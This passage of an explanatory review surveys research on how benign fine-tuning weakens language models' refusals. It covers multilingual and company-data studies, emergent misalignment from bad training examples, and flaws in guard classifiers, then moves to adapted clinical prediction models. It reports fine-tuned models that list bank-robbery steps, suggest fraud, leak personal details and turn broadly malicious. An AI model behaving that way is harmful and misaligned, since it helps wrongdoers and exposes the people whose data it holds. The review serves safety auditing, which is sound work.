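The refusal rate for harmful requests fell in 15 of the 16 combinations. Fine-tuning on mathematics lowered it by 0 to 5.6 percentage points, and fine-tuning on general instructions lowered it by 26 to 44. Fine-tuning on code barely lowered the rate for Qwen3-4B but reduced it from 78% to under 14% for Llama-3.2-3B. Knowing only that a site trained its model on code is therefore not enough to tell whether the refusal rate fell slightly or sharply.

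Knowing the base model isn't enough to predict drift either, since Qwen3-4B lost 31 points after fine-tuning on general instructions. An auditor also can't rate models and datasets separately and add the two ratings, because the smaller Llama lost more than the larger one after fine-tuning on code and legal text, but less on medical text. Seth and colleagues conclude that developers should measure drift in each version they deploy.

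Fine-tuning on mathematics can make a model carry out more harmful requests, even though mathematics looks like a safe exception in this table. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights, and measured the share of harmful requests that each version carried out. School mathematics problems changed this share by only a few points in most of the models, but raised it by 23 to 35 points in all three training runs of OLMo-2-13B.

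The form of the fine-tuning data may predict harmful compliance better than its subject does. Cao and colleagues separated general instructions, including coding instructions, from exercises with a definite answer, such as mathematics problems and medical exam questions. Training on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, raised harmful compliance by at least 10 points in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven main models. Dolly, another such dataset, did so in 18 of 21 runs, and coding instructions did so in 15 of 21. The exercises rarely caused an increase that large. For example, Llama-3.1-8B refused to explain how to rob a bank before training and after training on mathematics problems, but started listing steps after training on Alpaca.

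The form of the data could explain why medical exam questions did little harm here while SafeTune's medical data lowered scores by 16 to 24 points, though the two studies also used different models and tests. It cannot explain why the four models in the SafeTune grid differed on code, because all four went through the same recipe. Another comparison from around 2026, *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning*, found that ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate of successful harmful requests from 4.5% to 14% with medical data and to 81% with financial data.

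Results also varied by chance. When Cao and colleagues repeated a run with the same model and data but a different random seed, harmful compliance typically changed by about 5 points, and once by 26. In 4 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, some runs crossed the 10-point line and others didn't. Seth and colleagues ran each combination only once, so their small losses on mathematics could be noise, but seed differences of this size are much too small to explain the 64-point gap between models on code.

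Harmful compliance also depended on the training method. Fine-tuning on the instruction datasets raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate from 0.7% to between 34% and 59% with LoRA adapters, and to between 54% and 84% with full fine-tuning. In every version, the model's internal states still separated harmful from harmless requests, which fits Guo and colleagues' view that fine-tuning disrupts the step from recognising a harmful request to refusing it.

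### A company's own messages

Most of these training sets are public collections that no hospital or shop would use unchanged. The experiment closest to a site training on its own records is in Choudhari and Singh's *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned open chat models with up to 8 billion weights on 5,000 real pairs of messages from booking support. One version of the data left out customers' personal details, another kept them, and a third kept them but swapped the roles of the two people in each exchange.

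Before fine-tuning, the models strongly refused 42.6% of harmful requests on average, but afterwards they strongly refused fewer than 10%. The drop was largest when the training data contained personal details, and those models also gave harmful answers that leaked such details at double-digit rates. The researchers also asked philosophical questions to test the models on topics far from their work. The fine-tuned models often brought their answers back to bookings, and those trained on personal details sometimes gave out identifying information unrelated to the question. Swapping the roles reduced the leaks but did not reliably restore refusals.

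Choudhari and Singh conclude that removing personal details protects safety as well as privacy. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because they also found that specialising a model on harmless data can reduce refusals by itself. The models refused fewer than half of the harmful requests even before fine-tuning. A better-protected base model might lose less, or it might lose more because it starts with more refusals.

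A site can't rely on a small dataset to prevent leaks. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning on small, specialised datasets may reduce memorisation but does not eliminate the risk. It adds that speakers of minority languages may be easier to identify in such data. This would be a concern for a clinic where only a few patients speak a particular language.

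### The same lessons in nine languages

A company with branches in several countries might fine-tune one assistant separately for each language. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested how much the language alone changes the result. They prepared 1,000 harmless questions and answers in English, checked by hand that none touched on safety, and machine-translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They trained six small models, with 0.6 to 4 billion weights, on each language in turn.

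The team tested each model on 440 harmful requests, in English and in the language it was trained in. The table shows the share of requests that three of the models complied with before and after one epoch of training. Each figure after training is an average over three runs.

| Model | Training language | Requests in English | Requests in the training language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2% → 65.5% | same test |
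| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5% → 38.4% | same test |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2% → 69.8% | same test |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
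| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

After Hindi training, Llama-3.2-1B became more willing to answer harmful requests in English and less willing in Hindi, so a site that tested it only in Hindi would have thought it had become safer. By contrast, training in other languages generally made the larger Gemma-3-4B more cautious in English. But after Portuguese training, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese, an increase that testing only in English would have missed.

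Qwen3-0.6B looks safer throughout, but it also became less willing to answer ordinary requests, and Hawkins and colleagues suspect that training damaged it more generally. General knowledge scores could not replace a safety test, because they rose in one model and fell in another as compliance with harmful requests increased.

The training in this study was fairly aggressive, so the team repeated part of it with a gentler setting. Harmful compliance still changed, though usually by less, and Llama-3.2-1B's compliance in Hindi rose slightly, to 25.3%, instead of falling as it had before. Translation quality may also have affected some results. Native speakers rated 17% of the sampled Irish translations as inaccurate, compared with no more than 2% in any other language.

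### How closely local data resemble the safety training

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* that when local data resemble the data used to teach the base model to refuse, fine-tuning changes the same parts of the model and overwrites the effects of the safety training. A site seldom knows what data its vendor used for that training.

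Developers rarely publish their safety training in full, so the team trained its own models, starting from versions of Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion weights and no safety training. They taught these models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. For each local task, they drew the safety data from a pool of 7,774 examples, choosing the 1,000 or 5,000 most similar to the local data, the same number of the least similar, or a random selection. They measured similarity by the angle between the model's internal representations of two examples. The harmless local tasks were following Alpaca's general instructions and summarising chat conversations.

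After local training on harmless tasks, the models with the least similar safety data gave the fewest harmful answers in all eight comparisons, 3 to 10 points below the models with the most similar data. The gap was largest for the 13-billion-parameter model trained to summarise chats, which gave harmful answers to 70.0% of requests with the least similar safety data and 80.3% with the most similar. Some of that gap probably existed before local training, because models with similar safety data started out about 6 points worse on average. In three of the eight comparisons, models with random safety data gave more harmful answers than those with the most similar data, which would not be expected from the theory.

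The amount of safety data made a bigger difference. After learning to summarise chats, the 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 48–55% of requests if its safety training had used 1,000 examples, 36–39% with 5,000, and 30% with the whole pool.

Hsiung and colleagues suggest that vendors compare a customer's data with the safety data used to train several base models, then offer the model whose safety data overlaps least with the customer's. A vendor could do this without disclosing its safety data. It would still need to test the fine-tuned model, since in these experiments even models trained on the least similar safety data gave harmful answers to at least 36% of requests after fine-tuning.

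### Training time, model size and the kind of request

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, give evidence that short experiments may exaggerate the problem. They trained four models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, for five epochs instead of one, mostly on tasks whose answers a computer could check. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two epochs and then less common. By the end, the two 8-billion-weight models were about as safe as before, Qwen3-4B was safer, and only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, was more harmful on average.

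Accuracy on the task kept rising for nearly every model and was usually highest at the end. A site would probably keep that final version, which would have most of the benefit and little of the harm measured earlier in training. Hawkins and colleagues likewise found the largest safety changes after one epoch rather than three. But the recovery may depend on the task, and the automatic judge in the five-epoch study wrongly labelled some incoherent answers as harmful. *Objective Matters* (2026) compared six training objectives, the quantities that training is meant to improve. The choice of objective made little difference to safety in small runs but became a main influence on resistance to hostile requests as the amount of training grew.

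Small updates may do little harm. In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for Llama-3.1-8B on 500 legal, 476 cybersecurity and 1,131 engineering examples, stopping once the training error reached a set level. They tested the models with automated attacks that search for wordings a model will not refuse. The attacks' average success rate was 18.8% before training. It rose by 1.2 points after training on the engineering data and by 2.9 points after training on either the legal or the cybersecurity data. All the rates move in steps of 1.25 points, which suggests about 80 test requests per attack, so these rises amount to a few requests. The model's general abilities stayed about the same.

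Fine-tuning on a small number of examples can still weaken refusals considerably. In the runs that ended with weaker refusals, Cao and colleagues found that harmful compliance rose by 9 points in the first 200 examples and by 22 points overall. Their learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was four times that of Pandey and colleagues, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results.

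Most of the evidence on harmless data comes from open models with fewer than 35 billion weights. This range includes many of the models a site could run on its own servers, but not the much larger ones that vendors host. The main vendor-hosted model tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo, is several generations old. Among the open models, larger ones were not consistently safer or less safe after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on instruction data increased compliance with harmful requests less in Qwen3-32B than in Qwen3-8B, but in the experiments on safety data, Llama-2 13B usually ended up less safe than Llama-2 7B.

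The tests are also narrow. Most are single, direct requests for something plainly harmful. Seth and colleagues did not test harmful requests spread over a long conversation or instructions hidden in a document the model reads, both of which matter for a hospital assistant that summarises letters from outside. However, most staff will never ask such an assistant for help with a crime, so a large fall in refusals may have no visible effect on daily work.

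### When the training examples are bad

The experiments described so far used training examples that were meant to be correct and helpful. Emergent misalignment is a different effect, in which training on bad examples in one narrow subject makes a model's answers on unrelated subjects harmful too. Betley and colleagues discovered it by fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

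Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced and extended the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and produced a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each question. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set separately and tested it with 44 unrelated questions. After training on wrong advice about cars, the model suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money.

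Wrong answers in every subject had this effect, but correct answers to the same questions did not. A site that fine-tunes a model on correct data can still weaken its refusals, but correct data did not produce this broader misalignment. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) also notes that harmless versions of such datasets cause no comparable misalignment.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and it was concentrated in models with more than 200 billion weights. The small models that sites run themselves may therefore be less prone to it, although fine-tuning can easily remove their refusals.

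Misalignment and weakened refusals can also appear at different points in training. In that study, models mastered their task before they became misaligned, and in most cases stopping early avoided the misalignment while keeping over 90% of the task performance. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that refusals were weakest early in training. A site that stops early to avoid misalignment could therefore end up with a model whose refusals are at their weakest, so it would need to test for both problems before choosing a version.

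### Could ordinary errors in records cause it?

A site's records always contain some mistakes, so it matters how many bad examples it takes to damage a model. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct and incorrect examples mixed in different proportions. With 10% incorrect data, task performance and safety were already far below the original model's. According to the paper, both can deteriorate severely when 10% to 25% of the data is incorrect. When less than half the data was correct, the models became thoroughly unreliable.

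No single percentage is likely to hold everywhere, because some bad examples affect the model more than others. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* reports that removing 20% of the bad examples could lower the rate of misaligned answers by 5 points or raise it by 10, depending on which ones the researchers removed.

Error rates above 10% do occur in practice, as in the nine-language study's Irish translations, where the errors were unintentional. But most of the errors in emergent misalignment experiments are complete, fluent pieces of bad advice that a model was instructed to write. A misspelt name, a missing test result or a wrong billing code doesn't teach a model to mislead the person it is talking to.

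The most relevant evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on text written by people. This produced broad misalignment only when the resulting model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned, which suggests that scattered, ordinary errors would seldom be enough to cause it. The evidence is indirect, because none of these studies trained a model on a site's own records with a known error rate.

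Records that repeat the same plausible bad advice would be a greater concern. A support archive might contain years of wrong instructions from one team, or a clinic's old messages might recommend doses that doctors no longer prescribe. Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and reviewers are also less likely to notice the subtle errors. Even if such records never make a model malicious, they can make it worse at its job, so a site has reason to check a sample before training on them.

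## Audits of fine-tuned models, and errors in the safety tests themselves

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers fine-tuned the models themselves. An audit tests models that other people have trained and published, which are closer to what a hospital or law firm would download. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 100 models, including widely used medical and legal models, as well as controlled adaptations of open models and the base models they came from. The controlled adaptations are less realistic, but they make it easier to tell what the fine-tuning did, because the makers of published models may have changed several things at once.

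Seth and colleagues used both general safety tests and tests designed for particular fields. Harmless fine-tuning changed the scores by large amounts, but in no consistent direction. Models often improved on some tests and got worse on others, even within one family of models, so whether a model counted as safer after fine-tuning depended on which test an auditor chose.

Developers and regulators typically assess only the base model, assuming that its safety survives fine-tuning. Khan and colleagues conclude that each fine-tuned model also needs its own tests, in conditions like those of its intended use.

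### Medical models and their general-purpose counterparts

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts on violation rate, the share of a model's responses that broke safety requirements. The medical model had the lower rate in 7 of the 14 pairs. On average, the medical models' rate was 3.4 percentage points lower, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. With so few pairs, the comparison can't rule out a modest average effect in either direction.

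The UltraMedical models, built on Llama 3 and 3.1, consistently had lower violation rates than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models had higher rates. The version of MedGemma with 4 billion weights had a higher rate than its counterpart, but the version with 27 billion had a lower one. A hospital therefore learns little about a model's safety from the label "medical", or from tests of a different size of the same model.

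*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion from a single pair of models. A version of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on medical text did worse than its base model on every safety-related measure. Its score on a fairness index was 0.675, down from 0.850 for the base model and the lowest of the seven models in the study. In a test of how models handle contradictions, the medical version got 12 cases wrong that a reference model, DeepSeek, got right, compared with 8 for the base model. The paper suggests that medical fine-tuning may teach a model to match medical terms at the expense of consistent reasoning. But a gap of four cases is weak evidence, and one pair can't establish a general effect when the 14 pairs split evenly.

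The choice of models also affects what an audit finds. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) used models from public websites such as Hugging Face. The researchers read the descriptions of the highest-ranked candidates and typically chose three or four varied versions of each base model. Some had been trained for coding or cybersecurity, but others had been trained on harmful data or altered to remove refusals. The researchers acknowledge that their sample favours well-documented models. Results averaged over such a mixture are a poor guide to what happens when a shop fine-tunes a model on its own customer messages.

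### What a general test misses

Two standard safety tests can give very different results for the same model. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on medical data and found that it refused 79.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench. The tests use different requests and different methods of judging the answers, and either difference could account for the gap.

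General tests may also leave out the questions that matter most in a particular field. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested models on 1,100 high-risk medical queries and found that models that seemed safe elsewhere were not reliably safe on these queries. The general-purpose models were weakest on subjects such as toxicology, chronic poisoning, anaesthesia and drug misuse. Closed commercial models did better on average but also gave unsafe answers.

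Seth and colleagues describe two cases that show what this can mean for a site. They fine-tuned a lending assistant on 1,035 loan decisions, and Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 doctor-patient consultations.

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| **Lending assistant** | | |
| General harmful requests refused | 91.5% | 87.5% |
| Unfair-lending prompts refused | 8.3% | 0% |
| Answers with a biased justification | 66.7% | 95.8% |
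| Decision-quality score | 0.341 | 0.524 |
| **Clinical assistant** | | |
| HarmBench requests refused | 87.0% | 57.5% |
| AdvBench requests refused | 96.0% | 81.5% |
| Medical exam questions answered correctly | 52.5% | 50.6% |

A lender that checked only general refusals and decision quality would have considered the fine-tuning a success. The general refusal rates move in steps of half a percentage point, which suggests the test used about 200 requests. If so, the model refused only eight fewer requests after fine-tuning, a difference that could be chance. The harm appeared only with prompts that pushed the model towards unfair lending. After fine-tuning, nearly all its answers to these prompts justified a decision by a protected trait such as sex or religion.

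These lending percentages are all multiples of one twenty-fourth, so the team probably used 24 prompts. If so, the fall in refusals from two to none could easily be chance, but the rise in biased justifications from 16 to 23 probably isn't. A model can also respond acceptably without refusing, by assessing the loan on income and debts alone. At least six answers neither refused nor gave a biased reason before fine-tuning, and only one did afterwards.

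Most of the problem was already in the base model, which refused only 8.3% of the unfair-lending prompts and gave biased justifications in two-thirds of its answers. A before-and-after comparison measures how much fine-tuning changed a model, with the base model's behaviour as the standard. This base model would have failed a test that allowed no biased justifications, even before fine-tuning.

In the clinical case, the general tests did reveal the problem. The exam score barely moved, but refusals fell by 29.5 points on HarmBench and 14.5 on AdvBench, and the model began to answer requests such as how to make illegal drugs. It refused fewer HarmBench requests than AdvBench ones, while the medical version of Llama-3.1-8B did the opposite. A site therefore can't adjust scores on the assumption that one of these tests is always stricter.

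Some answers don't fit a simple pass or fail. The team asked the clinical assistant how a nurse could take controlled drugs from a dispensing cabinet without leaving a record. The fine-tuned model kept repeating a stock sentence about regulatory requirements, without helping or refusing. This would be recorded as a failure if testers counted refusals, but as a pass if they counted harmful answers.

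### A guard checked against human readers

Reading thousands of answers takes time, so testers often use a guard, an automatic classifier that labels each answer as safe or unsafe. A guard that makes mistakes can still give a fair before-and-after comparison if it makes the same mistakes both times. But fine-tuning also changes the length and style of a model's answers, which may change how accurately the guard labels them. If 10% of a model's answers are harmful both before and after fine-tuning, but the guard flags only half of them before and all of them after, the measured rate will rise from 5% to 10%.

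In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) compared the results of a guard model, Qwen3Guard, with the judgements of human readers. They fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion weights, on 600 harmless examples each in English, Korean and Chinese. They then tested it with 291 harmful requests in each of those languages and in Swahili, which the fine-tuning data did not include. Qwen3Guard flagged 17.9% of the Korean answers, up from 5.2% before fine-tuning. The English rate rose by only 0.9 percentage points, which could be chance.

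The team preregistered its main predictions, meaning that it recorded them, and how it would test them, before running the evaluations. This makes it harder for researchers to try many comparisons and present a lucky one as the result they expected. The team trained the model with three random seeds but already knew the result for one of them when it registered the predictions, so only the other two could confirm anything. Three predictions held:

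- The guard-flagged rate rose more in Korean than in English.
- Refusals of harmful requests fell in Swahili.
- A repair method kept the Korean rate below that of ordinary fine-tuning.

The team never tested a fourth prediction, which required a clean set of Korean training data, because too many of the Korean examples failed a quality check. It treats all its other findings as exploratory, including the outside readers' judgements. It ran many of these exploratory analyses without adjusting for their number, so a few may have given positive results by chance.

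Refusals and harmful answers did not always change together. English refusals fell by 5.3 points with no detected rise in flagged answers, since a model can respond to a harmful request without providing anything harmful. The many experiments that measure only refusals therefore call for caution.

To check the guard, four people read Korean answers from one of the three training runs without being told which version of the model had written them. One was an author of the paper, and the other three were native Korean speakers from outside the team. The team also repeated the experiment on Granite 4.1 3B, an IBM model. The table shows how many answers each reader considered unsafe and how many the guard flagged for the same prompts.

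| Model | Reader | Prompts | Reader: before → after | Guard: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya | Author, first reading | 94 | 1 → 5 | 2 → 11 |
| Tiny Aya | Author, second reading | 145 | 5 → 11 | 6 → 18 |
| Tiny Aya | Outside reader A | 225 | 11 → 28 | 13 → 54 |
| Tiny Aya | Outside reader B | 150 | 26 → 52 | 12 → 53 |
| Tiny Aya | Outside reader C | 150 | 12 → 39 | 12 → 53 |
| Granite | Author | 150 | 83 → 84 | 31 → 66 |
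| Granite | Outside reader A | 75 | 9 → 14 | 12 → 30 |
| Granite | Outside reader B | 50 | 9 → 20 | 9 → 23 |
| Granite | Outside reader C | 49 | 7 → 15 | 8 → 22 |

For Tiny Aya, the outside readers saw a disproportionate number of prompts on which the guard's verdict had changed. After correcting for this, Nikkumbh and colleagues found that harmful answers rose by 6.0, 10.4 and 9.6 points according to readers A, B and C, compared with 14.1 points according to the guard. All three readers therefore confirmed the rise, but put it at about 40% to 75% of the guard's figure.

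The number of unsafe answers went up in both of the author's readings of Tiny Aya, but not by enough to establish a real increase. This is probably due more to the smaller number of prompts than to a different idea of harm, because reader A and the author agreed on 370 of the 378 answers they both marked. Fine-tuning also changed the length of the answers, so the author could often guess which version of the model had written an answer.

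Reader B's marks suggest that the guard overstated the change because it missed a larger share of the base model's unsafe answers. Of the answers B considered unsafe, the guard had flagged 9 of 26 from the base model and 45 of 52 from the fine-tuned one. The selection of prompts exaggerates this difference, but the guard also flagged a larger share of the fine-tuned model's answers among those the author considered safe, including in a random sample of prompts.

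The team tested for the same effect with 250 harmless requests worded to resemble dangerous ones. After fine-tuning, the guard flagged 11.1% of Tiny Aya's Korean answers to them, up from 5.6%. If that increase were entirely guard error, and the same error affected the answers to harmful requests, the Korean rise on harmful requests would shrink from 12.7 points to 7.2. This correction is rough, because nobody read the answers, and a model that refuses less often produces more text that the guard might flag. It also doesn't explain the gap between languages, since the guard flagged 3.7 points more of the English answers to harmless requests too.

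In another exploratory run, the team trained Tiny Aya to write one-sentence news summaries. The rate of flagged Korean answers to harmful requests rose by 4.5 points, while the rate for harmless Korean requests did not change, so guard error is a less likely explanation here. The model got better at summarising, but its score on general tasks fell. The team also tried random changes to the weights, as large as those from the main fine-tuning, and detected no rise in flagged answers. This fits the geometric argument that a random change should barely affect safety.

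The rise did not depend on Korean training data. When the team left those data out, the guard still flagged about 18% of the Korean answers, and training on English alone raised the rate by 8 points. Testing only in English would have missed the change, as in one of Hawkins and colleagues' experiments.

The Granite results are less certain, and the team calls the rise in harmful answers likely but not established. The guard's Korean rate rose from 19.2% to 40.3%, but its rate on harmless Korean requests also rose, by 13.1 points. Readers B and C found an increase in harmful answers, while the author and reader A did not. The author judged more than half of the base model's answers unsafe, compared with 12% to 18% for the outside readers, who saw fewer prompts. They evidently applied different standards, which limits how far human readings can settle the matter.

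Nikkumbh and colleagues recommend testing a model in every language it will serve, running harmless requests through the same guard model, and having a native speaker read a sample of answers without knowing which version of the model wrote each one. The reading need not take long, since one reader marked 640 entries in under two hours. The choice of guard model also needs checking. Qwen3Guard agreed with the team's own labels on 24 of 30 Korean answers, exactly the 80% the team required, while three other guard models agreed on only 18 to 22.

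### How much results vary between runs

Factors other than the judge can also change test results. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) examined how much safety test results depend on trivial details of an experiment and on the randomness in language models. They found surprisingly large differences even after seemingly unimportant changes to the fine-tuning setup. They argue that researchers need to account for this variation when reporting safety results so that readers can compare studies.

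Some of the randomness comes from how a model writes. It usually picks each word at random, favouring likelier words, so it may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. If a model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time, testing it once will probably produce a refusal. But if 50 people make the same request independently, the chance that at least one gets an answer is over 99%.

Nikkumbh and colleagues avoided this variation by making the model always choose the most likely next word. When they repeated part of their evaluation on different hardware, none of the eight rates they checked changed by more than 1.4 points. Choosing words this way makes a test easier to repeat, but it covers only one of the answers a user might receive.

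Even when a test is repeatable, its results can vary between training runs. Cao and colleagues also saw this when they changed the training seed. Across the three seeds, the guard flagged between 15.5% and 19.2% of Tiny Aya's Korean answers.

Answer length also affects the measured rates. Nikkumbh and colleagues first cut off each answer after 256 tokens (words or parts of words). When they let Granite finish its answers, the base model's Korean rate fell from 19.2% to 14.4%, although its weights had not changed. The gap between the base and fine-tuned versions remained large, so the effect of fine-tuning was a more reliable finding than either rate alone.

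Sites often compress a model to fit it on a smaller computer, which can also affect its answers. When the team loaded the original Tiny Aya, without any fine-tuning, in a 4-bit format called NF4, the share of English answers that the guard flagged rose by 5.5 points in a single run. A different 4-bit format caused no detectable change. A site that plans to use a compressed model would therefore need to test the compressed copy, because results from the full-size version may not apply.

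## Multi-hospital studies that compare shared and locally adapted models

Adapting a medical model to a hospital's own data often makes it more accurate there. Much of the evidence comes from studies in which researchers run the base model and an adapted version on past patients' records and compare both sets of predictions with what happened. Four studies of this kind cover infections after surgery, COVID-19 screening, breathing-tube placement and deaths on medical wards.

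### How much accuracy improved

PERISCOPE is a commercial system that estimates, within an hour of an operation, the patient's risk of infection over the next 7 and 30 days. Van der Meijden, van Boekel and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Development and validation of artificial intelligence models for early detection*, using records of 253,010 operations at three hospitals. They trained a model on 46,770 operations at Leiden University Medical Centre, then tried it at Radboud, another Dutch academic hospital, and at Oost-Limburg, a non-academic Belgian hospital that does more orthopaedic surgery. They also retrained it on older records from each of those two hospitals and compared the original and retrained versions on operations from 2022 and 2023. The table shows the 30-day predictions before and after retraining.

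| Measure | Radboud | Oost-Limburg |
|---|---|---|
| Local operations used for retraining | 58,575 | 69,410 |
| Infection rate in the test years | 15% | 4% |
| AUROC | 0.77 → 0.82 | 0.85 → 0.91 |
| Calibration slope (ideal: 1) | 0.89 → 0.94 | 1.90 → 0.95 |
| Calibration intercept (ideal: 0) | −0.41 → −0.06 | −1.08 → −0.02 |

The gain raised the model's AUROC at Radboud to 0.82, the same as at Leiden. The 7-day predictions improved by similar amounts. The retrained versions also had a higher net benefit, a measure that counts the infections found and subtracts a penalty for false alarms. At an alert threshold of 10%, for example, nine false alarms cancel out one infection found.

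The paper calls this "updating", but the team seems to have trained a new model at each hospital, keeping only Leiden's list of 56 inputs and its training procedure. The result therefore shows that a hospital with tens of thousands of records can do better with its own model than with one from another hospital, but not that the other hospital's model contributed anything. Some of the gain may also reflect local prescribing habits, because the study counted more than 72 hours of non-preventive antibiotics as an infection. The chief executive and two employees of the company behind PERISCOPE are among the authors.

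A narrower task can need far less data. *Evaluation of the impact of artificial intelligence-assisted image interpretation* follows guidelines that place the tip of an intensive care patient's breathing tube 3–7 cm above the carina, the point where the windpipe divides. A study in NEJM AI, covering 2,313 patients at 23 hospitals in 12 countries, tested a model that measures this distance on X-rays. The original model's measurements differed from the radiologists' by 16.4 mm on average. Fine-tuning on about 50 X-rays from the hospital concerned cut the error by 24%, to 12.5 mm, according to *Improving Medical AI Accuracy through Continual Learning* (2025), a summary by Osaka Metropolitan University, which took part in the study.

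The gains were smaller in a study of COVID-19 screening at four English NHS trusts, which each run one or more hospitals. In *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022) trained a small neural network at each trust to detect infected emergency patients from their vital signs and routine blood tests. They tested each network at the other three trusts unchanged, with a new local threshold, and fine-tuned on half of the local training data. They set the thresholds to catch 85% of cases. Each figure in the table is the average for the three models trained at other trusts.

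| Trust | AUROC, as is | AUROC, fine-tuned | Cases caught, as is | Cases caught, local threshold | Cases caught, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 0.866 | 0.873 | 76% | 80% | 81% |
| Portsmouth | 0.869 | 0.889 | 67% | 79% | 80% |
| Birmingham | 0.860 | 0.870 | 71% | 88% | 86% |
| Bedfordshire | 0.915 | 0.925 | 86% | 86% | 86% |

Fine-tuning raised AUROC by 0.007 to 0.020. It used data from about 11,400 patients at Portsmouth, 3,100 at Birmingham and 350 at Bedfordshire. The team also trained a model from scratch at each trust, using twice as much local data. Those models did slightly better than the fine-tuned ones at the three larger trusts and slightly worse at Bedfordshire (0.902 against 0.925). The Bedfordshire result fits the expectation that small sites gain most from a model trained elsewhere, but the test set there contained only 29 cases, too few to confirm it.

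### Whether a smaller change would have been enough

At Portsmouth, the new threshold accounted for most of the extra cases detected. Of the 384 cases in the test set, the borrowed models detected on average about 258 unchanged, 304 with a local threshold and 308 after fine-tuning. Setting a threshold takes little data. The one for Bedfordshire was based on 236 patients, 30 of them infected. It also doesn't require access to the model's weights, which a vendor may refuse to give.

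This count leaves out the false alarms that the new threshold adds. The ranking stays the same, so the threshold can catch more cases only by flagging more people, many of them wrongly. A fine-tuned model with a better ranking can catch the same number of cases with fewer false alarms. Still, for a hospital mainly worried about missed cases, the Portsmouth figures are a good reason to try the threshold before anything more complicated.

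Even the "as is" models used some local data. Yang and colleagues assumed that hospitals could not share how they had prepared their data, so they rescaled each trust's measurements using that trust's own averages. This could remove harmless differences between the trusts' laboratory machines, but it could also hide real differences between their patients.

The PERISCOPE study did not try recalibration alone, but we can roughly estimate from its figures what a simple correction would have done. The slope and intercept in the table are the b and a of the recalibration formula, so they show the correction that the predictions needed. An intercept is usually calculated with the slope fixed at 1. If the team did this, the actual odds of infection at Oost-Limburg were about a third of the odds Leiden's model predicted.

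*ARMD-Predict* (2026), a tool for predicting antibiotic resistance, corrects for such a difference without retraining or any patient-level data. It needs only the outcome rate in the training data, π_train, and the rate at the new hospital, π_local:

logit(p_local) = logit(p_model) − logit(π_train) + logit(π_local)

The 30-day infection rate was 14.8% in Leiden's training data and 4.4% in Oost-Limburg's older records. The formula would therefore lower every prediction at Oost-Limburg by 1.33 on the logit scale. The reduction needed on the test data was 1.08, so the formula would have removed most of the error but overshot slightly. It probably overshot because Leiden's model already gave lower risks to patients having simple operations, and the formula corrects for them again.

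The formula would have barely changed the predictions at Radboud. Its infection rate was 14.5%, nearly the same as Leiden's, so the formula gives a correction of 0.02, but the predictions needed 0.41. Although Radboud looked the most like Leiden, its calibration error could not be detected from its infection rate, only by comparing predictions with local outcomes. Recalibration on those outcomes could then have fixed the average risk at both hospitals, but not the AUROC.

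Some models need little correction. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of AI for predicting sepsis and other infections after surgery, includes a model called GloSSI. Its AUROC was 0.738 in the 14,019 patients used to develop it and 0.730 in 8,464 others, and its calibration in the new patients was close to perfect, with a slope of 1.008 and an intercept of −0.098. However, its AUROC was lower than PERISCOPE's at each of PERISCOPE's three hospitals, even before PERISCOPE was retrained, so a model that performs consistently in new patients is not necessarily the more useful one.

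### Borrowing from other hospitals

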